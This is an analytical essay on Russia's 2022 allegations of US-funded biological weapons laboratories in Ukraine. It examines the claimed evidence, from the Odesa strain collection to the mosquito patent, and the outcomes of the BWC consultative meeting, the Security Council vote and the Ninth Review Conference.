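Russia told the other BWC members that it had retrieved more than 2,000 pages of evidence, but the dossier it circulated contains only a fraction of what it claims to have. Russian officials said the documents were classified and that many came from laboratories their troops had captured. Zanders found that many of the documents describing projects, budgets and contractors had been on open websites for years, including those of the US embassy in Kyiv and the Kyiv science centre that paid former weapons scientists. Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings, and Ukraine had described its disease surveillance to BWC members in four papers in 2004. Gaytandzhieva, the Bulgarian journalist who wrote about the Lugar Center, had published copies of some of the documents before the invasion.

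A secret label makes a document more persuasive because readers infer that someone had a reason to hide it. Anyone can test the label by searching for a project number or an unusual phrase and checking the date of the earliest copy. If the document was already public, it was not being hidden, although a public contract could still be a cover for something else. Some of the Russian documents look internal, such as an inspection report on an institute in Odesa. Russian troops never reached Odesa, so that report did not come from a captured building. Zanders thinks that some of the material Gaytandzhieva published may have come from the anti-plague station in Simferopol, in Crimea, which Russia seized in 2014. An unclear origin is a reason to ask for the original, but it does not make a document false. Liddle complained that Russia had quoted public documents wrongly or out of context, but he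 did not call the documents forgeries.

Poor copies make the claims harder to check. When Russia sent its questions to Washington in June 2022, the Americans replied that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable" and asked for legible ones. Russia refused and the next day called for the Geneva meeting.

Two examples show why Russia's claims need checking against the original documents. In *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), the Russian Federation wrote that the 2005 agreement obliges Ukraine to transfer copies of all strains collected there and makes information about the work sensitive by default. The agreement's terms are open to criticism, but they are narrower than that. It provides for samples on request, and for secrecy where the Pentagon marks information as sensitive. In *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance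 with obligations* (2022), Russia alleged that 46 laboratories had done research on dangerous pathogens under American control. The Pentagon's figure of 46 included health facilities and diagnostic sites.

Russia made a fairer complaint about American reporting, noting that the yearly declarations the United States files as confidence-building measures leave out projects abroad. The United States did not conceal those projects, since it described them to BWC members in its reports on peaceful cooperation, but someone who read only the yearly declarations would have missed them.

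### The strain collection in Odesa

Russia's most detailed claim concerns the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa. Experts from Ukraine's health ministry inspected its collection in December 2018. Russia quoted their report in Geneva, telling the United States that the institute had 422 storage units of cholera and 32 of anthrax. Russia argued that because Ukraine had seen no mass outbreaks of either disease in recent years, such amounts could not be for a peaceful purpose, which is the test the treaty sets.

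In its paper for Ukraine, Russia listed 422 cholera strains and 497 cholera "storage units", a term Liddle called ambiguous and misleading. If it means a tube or vial, the institute had about 1.2 tubes for each cholera strain and one for each anthrax strain, which is few even for a reference collection. The inspectors' complaint about many tubes of the same strain fits brucellosis better, with 279 units for 11 strains. For tularemia, Russia listed 189 strains but only 149 units. Every strain needs at least one tube, so the two lists cannot describe the same material.

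Russia then asked Ukraine to explain "more than two thousand storage units". The units it had listed, including 596 items of viral material in separate containers, add up to 1,553. The total passes 2,000 only if the 654 strains are counted separately from the tubes that hold them. Russia also dated the report 8 February 2018, more than ten months before the inspection it describes. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2022) later gave the date as 28 December. These discrepancies look like careless drafting, not proof of forgery, but they are good reason to read the whole report before relying on any of its numbers.

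Liddle replied that such a collection is normal for a country in that region. His experts found 32 recorded incidents of anthrax infection in Ukraine between 1997 and 2022, and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995. Think Global Health adds that laboratories often keep patient samples for long-term study, as well as strains for comparison and testing. The duplicates could plausibly be different "passages" of the same strain. A laboratory creates a new passage each time it regrows a strain, and microbiologists often keep earlier ones as a reference because bacteria change slightly as they multiply.

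Russia's own paper contains another innocent explanation. Some of the material came from Bioprom, a defunct company in Odesa, and had been used to make diagnostic or immunological products. A joint order of June 2002 told the institute and the company to set up a commission to check the strains and decide whether to keep them. According to the inspectors, the commission never did this. Inherited stock that was never sorted could explain why the institute held tubes that nobody could justify.

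Liddle went too far in arguing that keeping the cultures was justifiable "irrespective of the size" of the collection, because the treaty makes quantity part of the test. A better argument is that a few hundred small samples are not a militarily significant quantity. His published points also leave out the inspectors' finding that the institute could not show why it needed so many tubes.

Even a modest collection could seed a weapon, because one vial is enough to start a culture. Evidence of weapons work would therefore have to come from what was done with the collection. Investigators would look for large fermenters not explained by vaccine or test-kit production, equipment for drying and milling bacteria, experiments on how long the germs survive in air, or work to make them resist antibiotics. The two papers that Russia submitted contain none of this. According to Russia's account of the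 report, the institute ran three research projects in 2018, and only one, on tularemia, used the live collection. Russia treated this low activity as suspicious, and it does leave the collection's use unexplained. But it also suggests that the collection was mostly stored rather than used, which is hard to reconcile with a busy weapons programme.

### Whether the diseases matched Ukraine's needs

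Russia also objected more broadly to the choice of germs. It submitted a separate paper on the diseases Ukrainians suffer from, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022). Russia argued that the pressing problems were measles, rubella, diphtheria and tuberculosis, while the American programme paid for work on anthrax, tularemia, Crimean-Congo fever and rodent-borne hantaviruses. A project report of June 2019 reportedly confirmed that the programme studied only infections that DTRA considered a priority.

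The description is accurate, and the programme's purpose explains it. Congress had told the Pentagon to stop dangerous germs from reaching weapon-makers, so the Pentagon paid for work on the germs a weapon-maker would want and had no mandate to fight diseases such as measles. A secret weapons programme would probably have had a similar list of germs, so the list doesn't help distinguish a defensive programme from a weapons programme.

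Some of the infections that Russia listed as suspicious in the bat project matter more to Ukraine than Russia acknowledged. One is leptospirosis, which spreads through contaminated water and soil. *Operationalizing the One Health approach in a conflict-affected setting*, a 2026 review of Ukrainian work on diseases shared by people and animals, gives a rate of 1.06 reported cases per 100,000 people in 2023, higher than in many EU countries, and calls this a substantial public health concern.

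Glanders, a disease of horses that can kill people, is a harder case, because Russia says that Ukraine has never recorded it. Countries do prepare to detect diseases they do not have, and Liddle said in general terms that local outbreaks are not the only reason to study a germ, though his statement does not mention glanders. Ukraine could settle most of the doubt by publishing the project's protocol and results. Russia's account of the project is muddled, because the same paper describes TAP-6 first as a survey of swine fever in wild boar and later as a study of glanders.

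Russia also objected that the boar survey covered regions bordering Russia and Belarus. Russia estimated its own losses from African swine fever between 2008 and 2021 at more than 47 billion roubles. Those losses show that the virus was already circulating on the Russian side, so a Ukrainian veterinary service had good reason to test boar near that border.

### Migratory birds and bats

Russia based its claim about animals on two projects, UP-4 and P-781. It said that UP-4 examined whether migratory birds could spread highly pathogenic influenza and Newcastle disease, a lethal infection of poultry, and that P-781 examined whether bats could spread the germs they carry, including coronaviruses and the agents of plague and brucellosis. Both projects covered areas along the Russian border and, according to Russia, Russian territory. Russia argued that because birds and bats cross that border,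 they "can be considered as delivery means". The dossier also contained Flu Flyway, a proposal on bird flu from the veterinary institute in Kharkiv.

The project titles alone do not support this reading. The 2026 review openly lists UP-4 as a risk assessment, done in 2016 and 2017, of dangerous pathogens that migratory birds might carry over Ukraine. Liddle noted that the Kharkiv document was a pre-proposal, an early request for support to study how bird flu spreads among wild birds in Europe, so it shows only what scientists wanted to do. The bat evidence he discussed was a presentation slide on the risk of new infections from insect-eating bats in Ukraine and Georgia. He said that researchers in many countries, including Russia, do similar work, but he named no examples. A list of Russian studies would have made his point much harder to dismiss.

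The best test here is which way the germs move. In a survey, scientists catch birds, take swabs or blood, and record what the birds already carry. In a weapons project, they would infect birds and release them, or alter a virus so that birds carried it further. Russia's paper describes surveys and contains no record of a release. Wild birds would also make a poor weapon, because nobody can control where they fly. Infected birds would land in Ukraine before they reached Russia and would fly back over Ukraine and its allies the next season.

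A survey produces data that a weapon-maker might want, such as which diseases are common near the border. This worry is reasonable, because staff at the Soviet anti-plague stations often contributed to a weapons programme without knowing it. But Russia would have to show what American recipients did with the data before the worry could count as evidence. The two question papers trace the money and the terms for sharing samples back to the Pentagon but show no weapons project there that used either.

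### The mosquito patent and the spraying drones

The United States issued patent 8,967,029, *Toxic mosquito aerial release system* (Calvert, 2015), on 3 March 2015. The patent describes a remote-controlled aircraft carrying a container in which mosquitoes breed and from which they fly out over a target. Russia quoted the inventor's claims that such a device could "wipe out 100 percent of the enemy troops" and that sickness can be a valuable military tool. It argued that American law grants patents only for complete descriptions of actual machines, so the container must exist and could be manufactured at once. It also relied on Article IV of the BWC, which obliges each member to prevent banned activities on its territory, including those of private persons.

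Russia is right that the patent describes a weapon. If someone built the device to infect soldiers, the treaty would forbid it. Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation, notes that the patent includes an argument that the device could fit treaty exceptions for sedating agents and protective uses. That argument is weak because the exception for protective work does not cover delivery devices designed for hostile use.

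Russia is wrong about patent law, because an applicant does not need to have built the invention. A patent lets its owner stop others from copying the invention but does not permit the owner to make it, and American criminal law against biological weapons still applies. Logically Facts found no sign of the government or the military in the patent. The recorded owner is TMARS Associates, trustee for a trust named after the invention. Russia's paper does not link the patent to a Ukrainian laboratory. Russian officials had already used the same idea against the Lugar Center in 2018. Liddle did not discuss the patent, although it was one of Russia's four main subjects. A full answer would have conceded that the patent's text reads like a weapon proposal, then shown that no official body commissioned or built the invention.

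The drone claim fails more plainly. Russia said that it had found drones in Ukraine with 30-litre tanks that could spray germs. As proof, it cited a letter on export controls from Baykar, a Turkish drone manufacturer, as showing that Baykar's drones could carry aerosol equipment of more than 20 litres. According to Liddle, Baykar explicitly wrote in the letter that they cannot. The British experts thought that the drones Russia described looked like farm sprayers made by the Chinese company DJI. That identification is tentative because they worked from documents and did not examine the aircraft, but the letter contradicts Russia's claim whatever the drones were.

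### The destruction of samples after the invasion

On 6 March 2022 the Russian government published orders in which Ukraine's health ministry told laboratories in Kharkiv and Poltava to destroy their collections of bacteria. The Intercept (2022) reported that the health ministry issued the orders on the second day of the invasion. The Russian defence ministry called this an emergency clean-up to remove traces of a military programme. The suspicion has some logic, because a government caught breaking the treaty would want to get rid of the evidence, and nobody can examine a strain once it has been destroyed.

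But a government with a lawful laboratory in an army's path has the same reason to act quickly. The Intercept pointed out that Russia later shelled Kharkiv, where a hit on the laboratory could have released the bacteria. Zanders says the Ukrainian scientists were following advice from the World Health Organization, which feared an attack on a laboratory and untrained soldiers handling what they found there. Ukraine would strengthen this reply by publishing the advice and its date, along with the orders and a full list of what each laboratory destroyed.

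The list would help to settle whether the clean-up was for safety or to hide a crime. Staff worried about a leak kill the live cultures, usually with heat, and leave the paperwork and ordinary equipment. People hiding a weapons programme would first remove the project files and any production machinery. Russia says it obtained thousands of pages of project documents, which is hard to reconcile with a thorough effort to destroy the evidence.

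### The alleged tests on psychiatric patients

Kovalchuk also accused the United States of experimenting on psychiatric patients in Georgia and Ukraine, and in 2022 the Russian defence ministry said such experiments had taken place in the Kharkiv region. This is the gravest of the claims because it alleges identifiable victims. It would also be among the easiest to document, because hospitals keep admission records, drug charts and death certificates.

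Russia nevertheless left this charge out of both papers discussed here, and Lentzos does not list it among the four subjects that Russia pressed in Geneva. Russian officials had a strong incentive to present hospital files if they had good ones. The omission suggests that Russia's diplomats doubted they could defend the charge against questions from other countries' experts, though it does not prove the charge false.

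Such a story could arise from lawful drug trials. Drug companies ran many ordinary trials in Ukraine before the war, including some of psychiatric medicines, and patients in those trials received unlicensed drugs from foreign sponsors. An investigator would need the protocol, the ethics committee's approval, the consent forms and the identity of the substance to tell a lawful trial from a crime. Psychiatric patients may be unable to consent freely, so a trial could be abusive without any connection to weapons. A trial would bear on the BWC only if the substance was a germ or toxin and the purpose was hostile.

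American and Ukrainian officials have rejected the weapons accusations as a whole, but a general denial does little to reassure someone worried about a particular hospital ward. The hospital's trial register for the years in question would be a better answer. Until an accuser names patients or produces records, there is no document to test.

### Soldiers, spies and the Kherson reports

Liddle gave too little attention to two parts of the dossier. Russia cited a 2018 plan under which American assistance went to Ukrainian defence ministry laboratories in Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa and Kharkiv. It also named the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research and the Naval Medical Research Center as American participants. Military doctors commonly run disease laboratories, because infections spread quickly among soldiers. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory body, recorded in an older survey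 that one Ukrainian defence ministry laboratory did diagnostic work and had a permit for the second most dangerous class of microorganisms. Still, the Pentagon's public description of the programme in March 2022 emphasised the health and agricultural authorities. Anyone who answers for the programme should name the military laboratories first and explain what they do.

The other part consists of reports from 2016 and 2017 that Russia attributes to the Kherson branch of Ukraine's security service. According to Russia, the branch's officers warned that DTRA's programmes were meant to gain control over Ukrainian microbiological laboratories and could let foreign specialists learn about strategic work. Russian troops occupied Kherson for most of 2022, so Russia's claim to have obtained the files is at least plausible.

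If the reports are genuine, they show that Ukrainian officers distrusted a foreign defence ministry's access to their laboratories. Suspicion of foreign access is part of such officers' job, and their concern, as Russia summarises it, was a loss of national control. Russia does not quote them as saying that anyone was making weapons. It would help to know whether the service's headquarters in Kyiv followed up the warnings. The British points do not mention these reports, so a reader could wrongly take the replies as complete.

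### Why the charge never closes

Russia ended its paper to Ukraine by asking what work the Odesa institute did with its collection between 2017 and 2019, why records on the strains were missing, and how the programme chose its diseases. These questions are reasonable whoever asks them, and they could be answered from laboratory logs and minutes.

Russia did not commit to accepting any answer. Ward (2022) said in *Right of Reply* that the Russian delegation had already made up its mind when it circulated a draft joint statement on the first day of the meeting. Ward was speaking for the United States, an opponent in the dispute, but Zanders, an outside scholar, also concluded that Ukraine and the United States could never adequately address the accusations because Russia kept raising new ones. In December 2022, after the Security Council had rejected an investigation, the Russian Foreign Ministry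 restated its case, again beginning with the Odesa collection.

By January 2024 the Russian Ministry of Defence (2024) had added to its accusations the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and a modified coronavirus made at Boston University. Neither concerns a Ukrainian laboratory. A defender who investigates each new item spends weeks answering it, while the accuser needs only another headline or patent to make the next claim. If the defender ignores an item, the accuser can say that a question remains open.

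A judge can limit an accuser's shifting from one claim to another by keeping a dated list of the claims. For each claim, the accuser should say in advance what evidence would answer it. Once the accuser receives an answer, it should withdraw the claim or explain why the answer falls short before adding another. The judge should consider new evidence about an old claim, but should not count a new claim as support for an old one that has failed, or treat the number of claims as evidence if each is weak. An accuser with a sound case loses little under this rule, because it can concentrate on its best evidence.

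### Real weaknesses in the laboratories

A badly run laboratory can endanger its staff and neighbours without making weapons. Houser, Koblentz and Lentzos distinguished safety problems from weapons work in a 2023 study in *Health Security*. They called the Russian accusations unfounded and warned that false charges can substantially damage disarmament. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Understanding Biosafety and Biosecurity in Ukraine* (2023), the study was about biorisk management, the work of preventing accidents, leaks and theft. *Diplomacy disrupted* cites the study to support the view that the laboratories do purely peaceful work, such as tracking disease and developing tests and treatments.

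The 2018 inspection in Odesa is the most concrete evidence of poor practice, though the account comes through Russia's summary. The institute had no documents on the actual condition of its strains. Eight cryogenic containers outside the national collection held viruses, including tick-borne encephalitis and some unidentified ones. The check on the Bioprom strains was more than 16 years overdue. An institute in this state might not notice a missing vial, which is the danger the threat reduction programme was set up to prevent. Thirteen years into the American agreement with Ukraine, that is a fair criticism of the institute and perhaps of the programme.

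Poor records make the weapons charge harder to answer, because the institute cannot produce a log to show what it did with each tube, but they are not evidence for the charge. A weapons designer has to know how virulent each strain is and whether it still grows, and the inspectors found that the institute had not documented the condition of its collection.

Other countries have helped to improve standards. The Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology's *Biosecurity Project in Ukraine* describes German cooperation there since 2016 to train specialists and strengthen biosecurity. The institute belongs to the German armed forces, and Russia has accused Germany as well as the United States. Germany also plans to rebuild destroyed laboratories in Kyiv and Kharkiv. War damage can cut power to freezers and break containment, and better record-keeping does not protect a laboratory against it.

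## Taking the accusation through the treaty's procedures in 2022

The BWC has a procedure for complaints like Russia's, but Russia waited four months to use it. It went first to the press and then to the UN Security Council, where it has a permanent seat and can easily call a meeting. Kirillov presented the charges in Moscow on 10 March 2022. The Council met on 11 March, according to its own record, though Zanders dates the meeting to 13 March.

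### Meetings in the Security Council, March to May

Vassily Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador to the UN, told the Council on 11 March that the Pentagon was financing and supervising at least 30 laboratories in Ukraine, and that their staff were trying to make plague, anthrax, cholera and other diseases more dangerous. The United States denied the accusation, and Albania's delegate warned against "a crescendo of allegations". But China and, more cautiously, Gabon, Ghana and Kenya said the concerns were serious enough for international attention.

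Izumi Nakamitsu, who heads the UN's disarmament office, said the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Her office repeated this at three later Council meetings, on 18 March, 13 May and 27 October. UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* reports that in October her deputy, Adedeji Ebo, told members the UN had "neither the mandate nor the technical or operational capacity" to investigate.

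People usually quote only the first of these statements, but each is hard to interpret without the other. An office that cannot inspect laboratories would probably not know about a secret programme, so its ignorance is weak evidence that none exists. Russia made roughly this point when it objected that the office relied on Ukraine's yearly declarations and could not verify them. The objection is fair, but it does not support the charge. Zanders thinks the office's statements strongly influenced the Council's elected members, perhaps because they came from the only speaker with no side in the war.

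The UN Secretary-General's mechanism for investigating biological weapons, which dates from the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s, covers only their alleged use. It did not apply because Russia was alleging development.

Russia took the charge to the Council again on 18 March and 13 May. In between, it raised the matter at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, and at an informal meeting of Council members on 6 April. On 13 May Nebenzia said that the laboratories had posed a real threat to Russia and cited this as a justification for the invasion. None of these meetings led to a decision. Russia could repeat the charge prominently at them without having to answer follow-up questions from other countries' experts.

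### The consultative meeting in Geneva

In Article V, the treaty's members promise to consult and cooperate over problems, but the article does not mention a formal meeting. Members agreed on the idea of one at their 1980 review conference and worked out procedures at those of 1986 and 1991. A member sends its request to one or more of the three depositaries, the governments that look after the treaty's formalities. These are Britain, Russia and the United States, so in 2022 the accuser and one of the accused were both depositaries. Russia addressed its request of 29 June to the other two. A request is enough to bring about a meeting, and nobody examines the evidence first.

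Only Cuba had used the procedure before, for its 1997 charge about the insect pest. It blamed an American aircraft that had flown over the island in October 1996, and asked the United States for an explanation that December. It received one in February, found it unsatisfactory and approached several UN bodies before calling for a meeting at the end of June 1997. Russia moved much faster, giving the United States 10 days to answer its questions and calling for the meeting 16 days after sending them, although the United States had promised a reply within 30 days of receiving legible documents. Zanders found no sign that Russia had consulted the American or Ukrainian government before June.

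The Cuban case had left few rules to follow. At a preparatory session on 27 July, members agreed to use the rules of procedure from the 2016 review conference and chose Hungary as chair because it had presided over that conference. The consultative meeting opened on 26 August and resumed from 5 to 9 September. Eighty-nine member states took part, along with Syria, which has signed but not ratified the treaty. The meeting was closed to international organisations and the public, but this time the UN published the working papers while it was under way.

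Russia asked its questions, and Ukraine and the United States answered. Forty-two other members then made national statements, as did Syria, before the three main parties spoke again. The meeting held no vote, so there is no official count of how many states believed each side. Not all of the 42 members dismissed the accusation, though *Diplomacy disrupted* gives 42 as the number of other states that did.

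The speakers fell into three groups. A small group supported Russia, and a larger one, mainly Western countries, called the charge fabricated. The third, almost as large as the second, made cautious statements that did not clearly side with anyone. It consisted mostly of African, Asian and Latin American states, including Brazil, Chile, Indonesia and South Africa. The other 44 members present made no national statement, though some EU members among them may have been content with the EU's.

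Russia's support is easier to count. On the last day, Belarus presented a joint statement on behalf of itself, China, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe, which held that the accused had not answered properly. Leaving out Russia and Syria, that is six of the 88 other members in the room. Iran made a broadly sympathetic statement of its own. Russia therefore failed to persuade the great majority. *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, an article Zanders wrote for The Trench that November, goes further, reporting that a large majority rejected the charge in their national statements. That claim is harder to reconcile with the number of countries that avoided taking a position.

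The meeting ended without agreement because any conclusion required a consensus that included Russia, Ukraine and the United States. States seldom admit to breaking a treaty or to making a mistaken accusation. Jozef Goldblat, an expert on disarmament law, had seen the problem in 1972, when he wrote that direct consultation was "redundant" between friendly states and "inoperative" between states at war.

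Russia made agreement even less likely by exasperating most other delegations. It continually raised new issues and circulated its draft of the joint statement on the first day of the September session. Two diplomats later spoke to Zanders anonymously. One recalled Russia repeatedly interrupting speakers, especially when they mentioned the war, and the other thought that Russia had no interest in the answers. Their accounts need some caution because they were describing an opponent, or at least a country few delegations sympathised with. The early draft is better evidence because its text and sponsors later appeared in a published paper.

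The chair's final report recorded no consensus on the outcome. Konstantin Vorontsov, who led the Russian delegation, said that the "overwhelming majority" of Russia's claims had gone unanswered and that Article VI should now be used. The lack of consensus doesn't support his claim, since Russia could have blocked consensus on its own whatever the answers were. The meeting also didn't formally clear Ukraine and the United States.

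### The complaint under Article VI

Under Article VI, a member that "finds" another in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council and must include all possible supporting evidence. The word "finds" implies that the accuser is certain. The Council "may" then investigate but is not required to act, and members promise to cooperate with any investigation. The treaty's negotiators first planned a companion resolution committing the Council in advance to act on complaints, without a veto, but they dropped it. Members never agreed on how an investigation should work, and none lodged a complaint before 2022.

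A member can complain without first holding a consultative meeting, but Russia had held one and presented the complaint as the next step. Nebenzia sent the complaint to the Council's president on 24 October. It ran to 309 pages by The Trench's count and contained Russia's questions, links to its Geneva papers, and material from its press conferences and earlier Council meetings. France's ambassador said after the vote that Russia itself had admitted it had no new information.

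Russia also attached a draft resolution, later numbered S/2022/821, to set up a commission of all 15 Council members. The commission would have investigated the complaint with help from the Secretary-General and the treaty's small support unit. It would have reported, with recommendations, by 30 November and informed the BWC's Ninth Review Conference, which was due to open in Geneva on 28 November.

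This plan had obvious faults. The commission would have included Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, but not Ukraine. The draft did not say who would chair it, how it would gather evidence or what would happen if its members disagreed. The same governments had just disagreed in Geneva, so they would probably have written opposing reports. They would also have had only four weeks after the vote to recruit experts, agree on methods, investigate and write.

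It is not clear whether the commission's investigators would have visited a laboratory. When the Council discussed the complaint on 27 October, Nebenzia spoke of "dispatching" a commission, but the draft did not mention visits and no other Russian official seems to have repeated the word. Investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission, even for areas under Russian occupation. Zanders draws a comparison with Halabja in Iraq, which UN investigators could not reach after the chemical attacks of March 1988 because Iran controlled the area. By October Russia had also held some of the Ukrainian sites for months, so nobody could have shown that the papers and samples there were as the staff had left them.

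Council experts held two rounds of talks on the draft. According to an unofficial account that Zanders cites, several members did not rule out an investigation but wanted the text to specify the commission's mandate, structure and working methods. Russia reportedly did not take up the suggestion. Zanders thinks Russia may have declined because the details could not have been negotiated before the review conference.

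### The vote of 2 November

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted for the draft; France, Britain and the United States voted against; and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if the three Western powers had abstained too.

According to Zanders, the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain together to avoid showing their divisions. Because a joint abstention can hide quite different opinions, the members' explanations of their votes are a better guide to what they thought. All of the ten except Gabon gave one, and the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) summarises them.

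Five of them said that Russia's evidence was not good enough. Mexico's ambassador argued that a complainant must provide evidence before the Council takes the next step, and that Russia had not done so in the debate or in the talks on the draft. He also thought that no commission could realistically report within 28 days. Norway's delegate said the annexes contained mostly Russia's own assertions, interpretations and conclusions, and objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. Ireland, Albania and Brazil also found the evidence insufficient, though Brazil's ambassador was milder and mainly regretted that the treaty had no binding verification system.

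The rest were less direct. Ghana's ambassador said that a complainant should need a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to call for an answer, and noted the lack of consensus in Geneva. But he also repeated Ghana's view that only further assessment by the relevant institutions could settle what Ukraine's laboratories were doing. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how Article VI should work before the Council set a precedent. India preferred consultations between the parties and a new verification protocol. Kenya said that credible allegations deserved serious treatment and that nobody should undermine the treaty.

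Half of the elected members said plainly that Russia had not justified an investigation, and none of them backed the commission it proposed, so the ten abstentions should not be read as indifference. They should not be counted as ten rejections of the charge either. China's ambassador voted for the draft because, in his view, Russia's questions in Geneva had not been fully answered and an investigation could clear up the matter. He did not say that the charge was true. The Trench suggests another possible motive, that China would have gained a seat on this commission and a precedent for sitting on any later one, but this is speculation.

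### Whether Russia and the United States should have voted

Russia and the United States both voted on Russia's complaint against the United States. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes and explicitly empowers the Council to investigate them. Russia's draft resolution did not say which chapter it relied on, but it lacked the language about threats to peace that normally marks a resolution under Chapter VII, which covers coercive measures. On a plain reading, both countries should therefore have abstained.

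In practice the Council has ignored this rule for decades. Members followed it about a dozen times between 1946 and 1960. For example, Britain abstained in 1947 on its dispute with Albania over the Corfu Channel, and Argentina abstained in 1960 after Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Since then permanent members have regularly voted on their own disputes. They can argue that the matter is a "situation" rather than a dispute, or that the Council is acting under another chapter. If another member objects, the Council has to decide whether the rule applies, and the permanent members claim a veto over that decision too.

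The rule is still in the Charter, and governments have kept invoking it. In February 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, Norway's delegate said that Russia should have abstained as a party to the dispute. Such objections make it hard to argue that UN members have tacitly abolished the rule. But the Council has never enforced it against an unwilling permanent member, and it is unclear what would happen to a vote cast in breach of it.

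The rule would not have changed the result in November 2022. Without the Russian and American votes, the draft would have had one vote in favour and two against, with the elected members still abstaining. The United States could have abstained without risk of the draft passing, and challenged Russia to do the same. It may have chosen not to because it would then have faced the same demand in its own later disputes.

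The rule would matter more in a case with stronger evidence. Suppose nine members wanted to investigate a well-supported complaint against a permanent member. If the accused had to abstain, it could not veto the investigation, although an allied permanent member still could. The rule would not cover later sanctions, because those come under Chapter VII.

Zanders separately questions whether the three Western votes amounted to a veto. Procedural decisions in the Council are not subject to veto, and he argues that this one was procedural because Russia asked the Council to set up a commission, not to consider the complaint itself. He also cites the president's announcement that the draft had "failed to obtain the required number of votes". After a veto, the president would have mentioned a permanent member's negative vote.

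The announcement is weaker evidence than Zanders suggests. A draft with only two votes in favour falls short of the required nine whatever its subject, so there was no need to mention the permanent members' negative votes. Most lawyers also treat a decision to investigate a dispute as substantive. Some diplomats from elected members agreed with Zanders, but at least one permanent member's legal experts did not. If he were right that the decision was procedural, neither the veto nor the duty to abstain would have applied, because both apply only to substantive decisions.

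### At the Ninth Review Conference

Four weeks after the vote, the BWC's members met in Geneva for their Ninth Review Conference, held from 28 November to 16 December. Review conferences, normally held every five years, are the treaty's main decision-making body. Russia raised the laboratories again there.

Annie Sundelson, lead author of *Diplomacy disrupted*, measured how much this disrupted the conference by listening to every public recording. She timed each statement about the Russian allegations and anything that followed from them, including interruptions and arguments over how to mention the complaint in the final text. These took up 184.95 minutes, or 5.47 per cent of the recorded time, which implies about 56 hours of recordings. She and a second researcher then separately sorted the Russian delegation's statements by theme and settled their differences by discussion.

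Russia spoke for 83.5 of those minutes, or 45 per cent. The Western group of states used 46.5 minutes and the Eastern European group 29.2. Everyone else, including the conference's officers, international organisations and the non-aligned states, used about 26 minutes. About half of the total was open argument over whether the charge had merit, with 49 minutes in favour and 45.1 against. Russia supplied 46.4 of the minutes in favour, and China the other 2.6.

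The paper calls the three hours a substantial loss, equal to one full session of a meeting held every five years. The total could be higher, because six of the 30 scheduled sessions were wholly or partly closed and nobody recorded the informal talks. It could also be somewhat too high, because it includes vague references to "compliance concerns" and to disinformation about biology, and Sundelson did the timing alone. Either way, about 5 per cent of the recorded time isn't very much for a formal charge that the treaty's members had spent a week discussing that September. Speakers other than Russia took up more than half of that time. The conference lost more through its consensus rule than through the hours spent on the accusation.

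Under that rule, a single objection keeps a proposal out of the decisions. Panama had proposed equal participation of men and women in work under the treaty, and attention to the different effects a deliberate outbreak could have on them. France, Senegal and Togo wanted an online platform for sharing good practice in laboratory safety and security. On 8 December the Russian delegation opposed both, arguing that members should first deal with the central articles of the treaty, where it said serious problems remained. The final document mentions the two ideas only in an annex.

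The laboratories may not have been Russia's real reason for blocking Panama's proposal. The Russian delegate said that his country had already given its general position on gender and thought the subject premature, so Russia might well have blocked the proposal anyway. The paper concedes more generally that the effects of the allegations cannot easily be separated from those of the war.

The clearest damage was to outside organisations. When NATO's representative began to criticise Russia's "profoundly irresponsible campaign of disinformation", the Russian delegation interrupted on a point of order and argued that international organisations had no formal right to speak. The president of the conference tried and failed to settle the matter privately, and the organisations that had not yet spoken lost their turn. A year later, Russia cited NATO's statement when it refused to adopt the rules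 for the 2023 meeting of members unless they barred international organisations and non-governmental groups from speaking. NATO was entitled to its opinion, but by attacking Russia from the floor it gave Moscow a pretext to stop groups with no part in the quarrel from speaking.

Russia made two proposals of its own, a form on which members would declare their biological activities outside their territory and a procedure for investigations under Article VI. According to the study, this put other delegations in an awkward position. If they agreed, they might seem to accept the accusation, and if they refused, they might lose Russia's consent on something else. Both ideas address real gaps, since yearly American declarations leave out projects abroad and the lack of an Article VI procedure had troubled several Council members a month earlier. Russia had shown little interest in such a procedure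 while its own draft was before the Council.

### The lost Final Declaration

The conference also failed to agree on its Final Declaration, the part of the final document in which members review how each article of the treaty has worked. With time running out, the president removed it. The members only just agreed on a programme of work until the next review conference.

Zanders and *Diplomacy disrupted* explain the failure differently. In the introduction to his paper, Zanders writes that Russia blocked any mention of the consultative meeting, the Council's vote or their outcomes. According to *Diplomacy disrupted*, Russia instead insisted on a statement that its concerns remained unresolved, while the United States, Ukraine and others thought it enough to record that members had invoked Articles V and VI that year.

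The final document does not settle this because it omits the disputed section. The best public evidence is the Russian delegation's closing statement of 16 December, in which the delegate complained that one state, evidently the United States, "would not put any words" about Articles V and VI into the declaration to resolve the situation. This fits the second account better, since Russia would be unlikely to complain about the omission if it had wanted it. But this is Russia's own version, and its claim that Washington refused any words at all conflicts with the study's report that the Americans would have accepted a bare mention.

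The two accounts probably differ less than they seem to. Later in his paper, Zanders cites as causes both Russia's refusal to acknowledge the outcomes and its frustration when others blocked its own wording. Most likely, both sides wanted the events mentioned, but each rejected the other's description of how they had ended. Readers could check this by comparing the successive drafts of the declaration, which are public. Without that check, it is safer to say that the quarrel over Russia's charge contributed to the loss of the declaration than that Russia alone removed it.

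### Whether Russia abused the procedures

Ward, the American representative in Geneva, called Russia's use of Article V "an abuse of and, indeed, a disgrace to, that very process". Britain, Ireland and France made similar accusations in the Council. Russia answered that it had done exactly what the treaty provides for and that Western countries had behaved as if the law did not apply to them.

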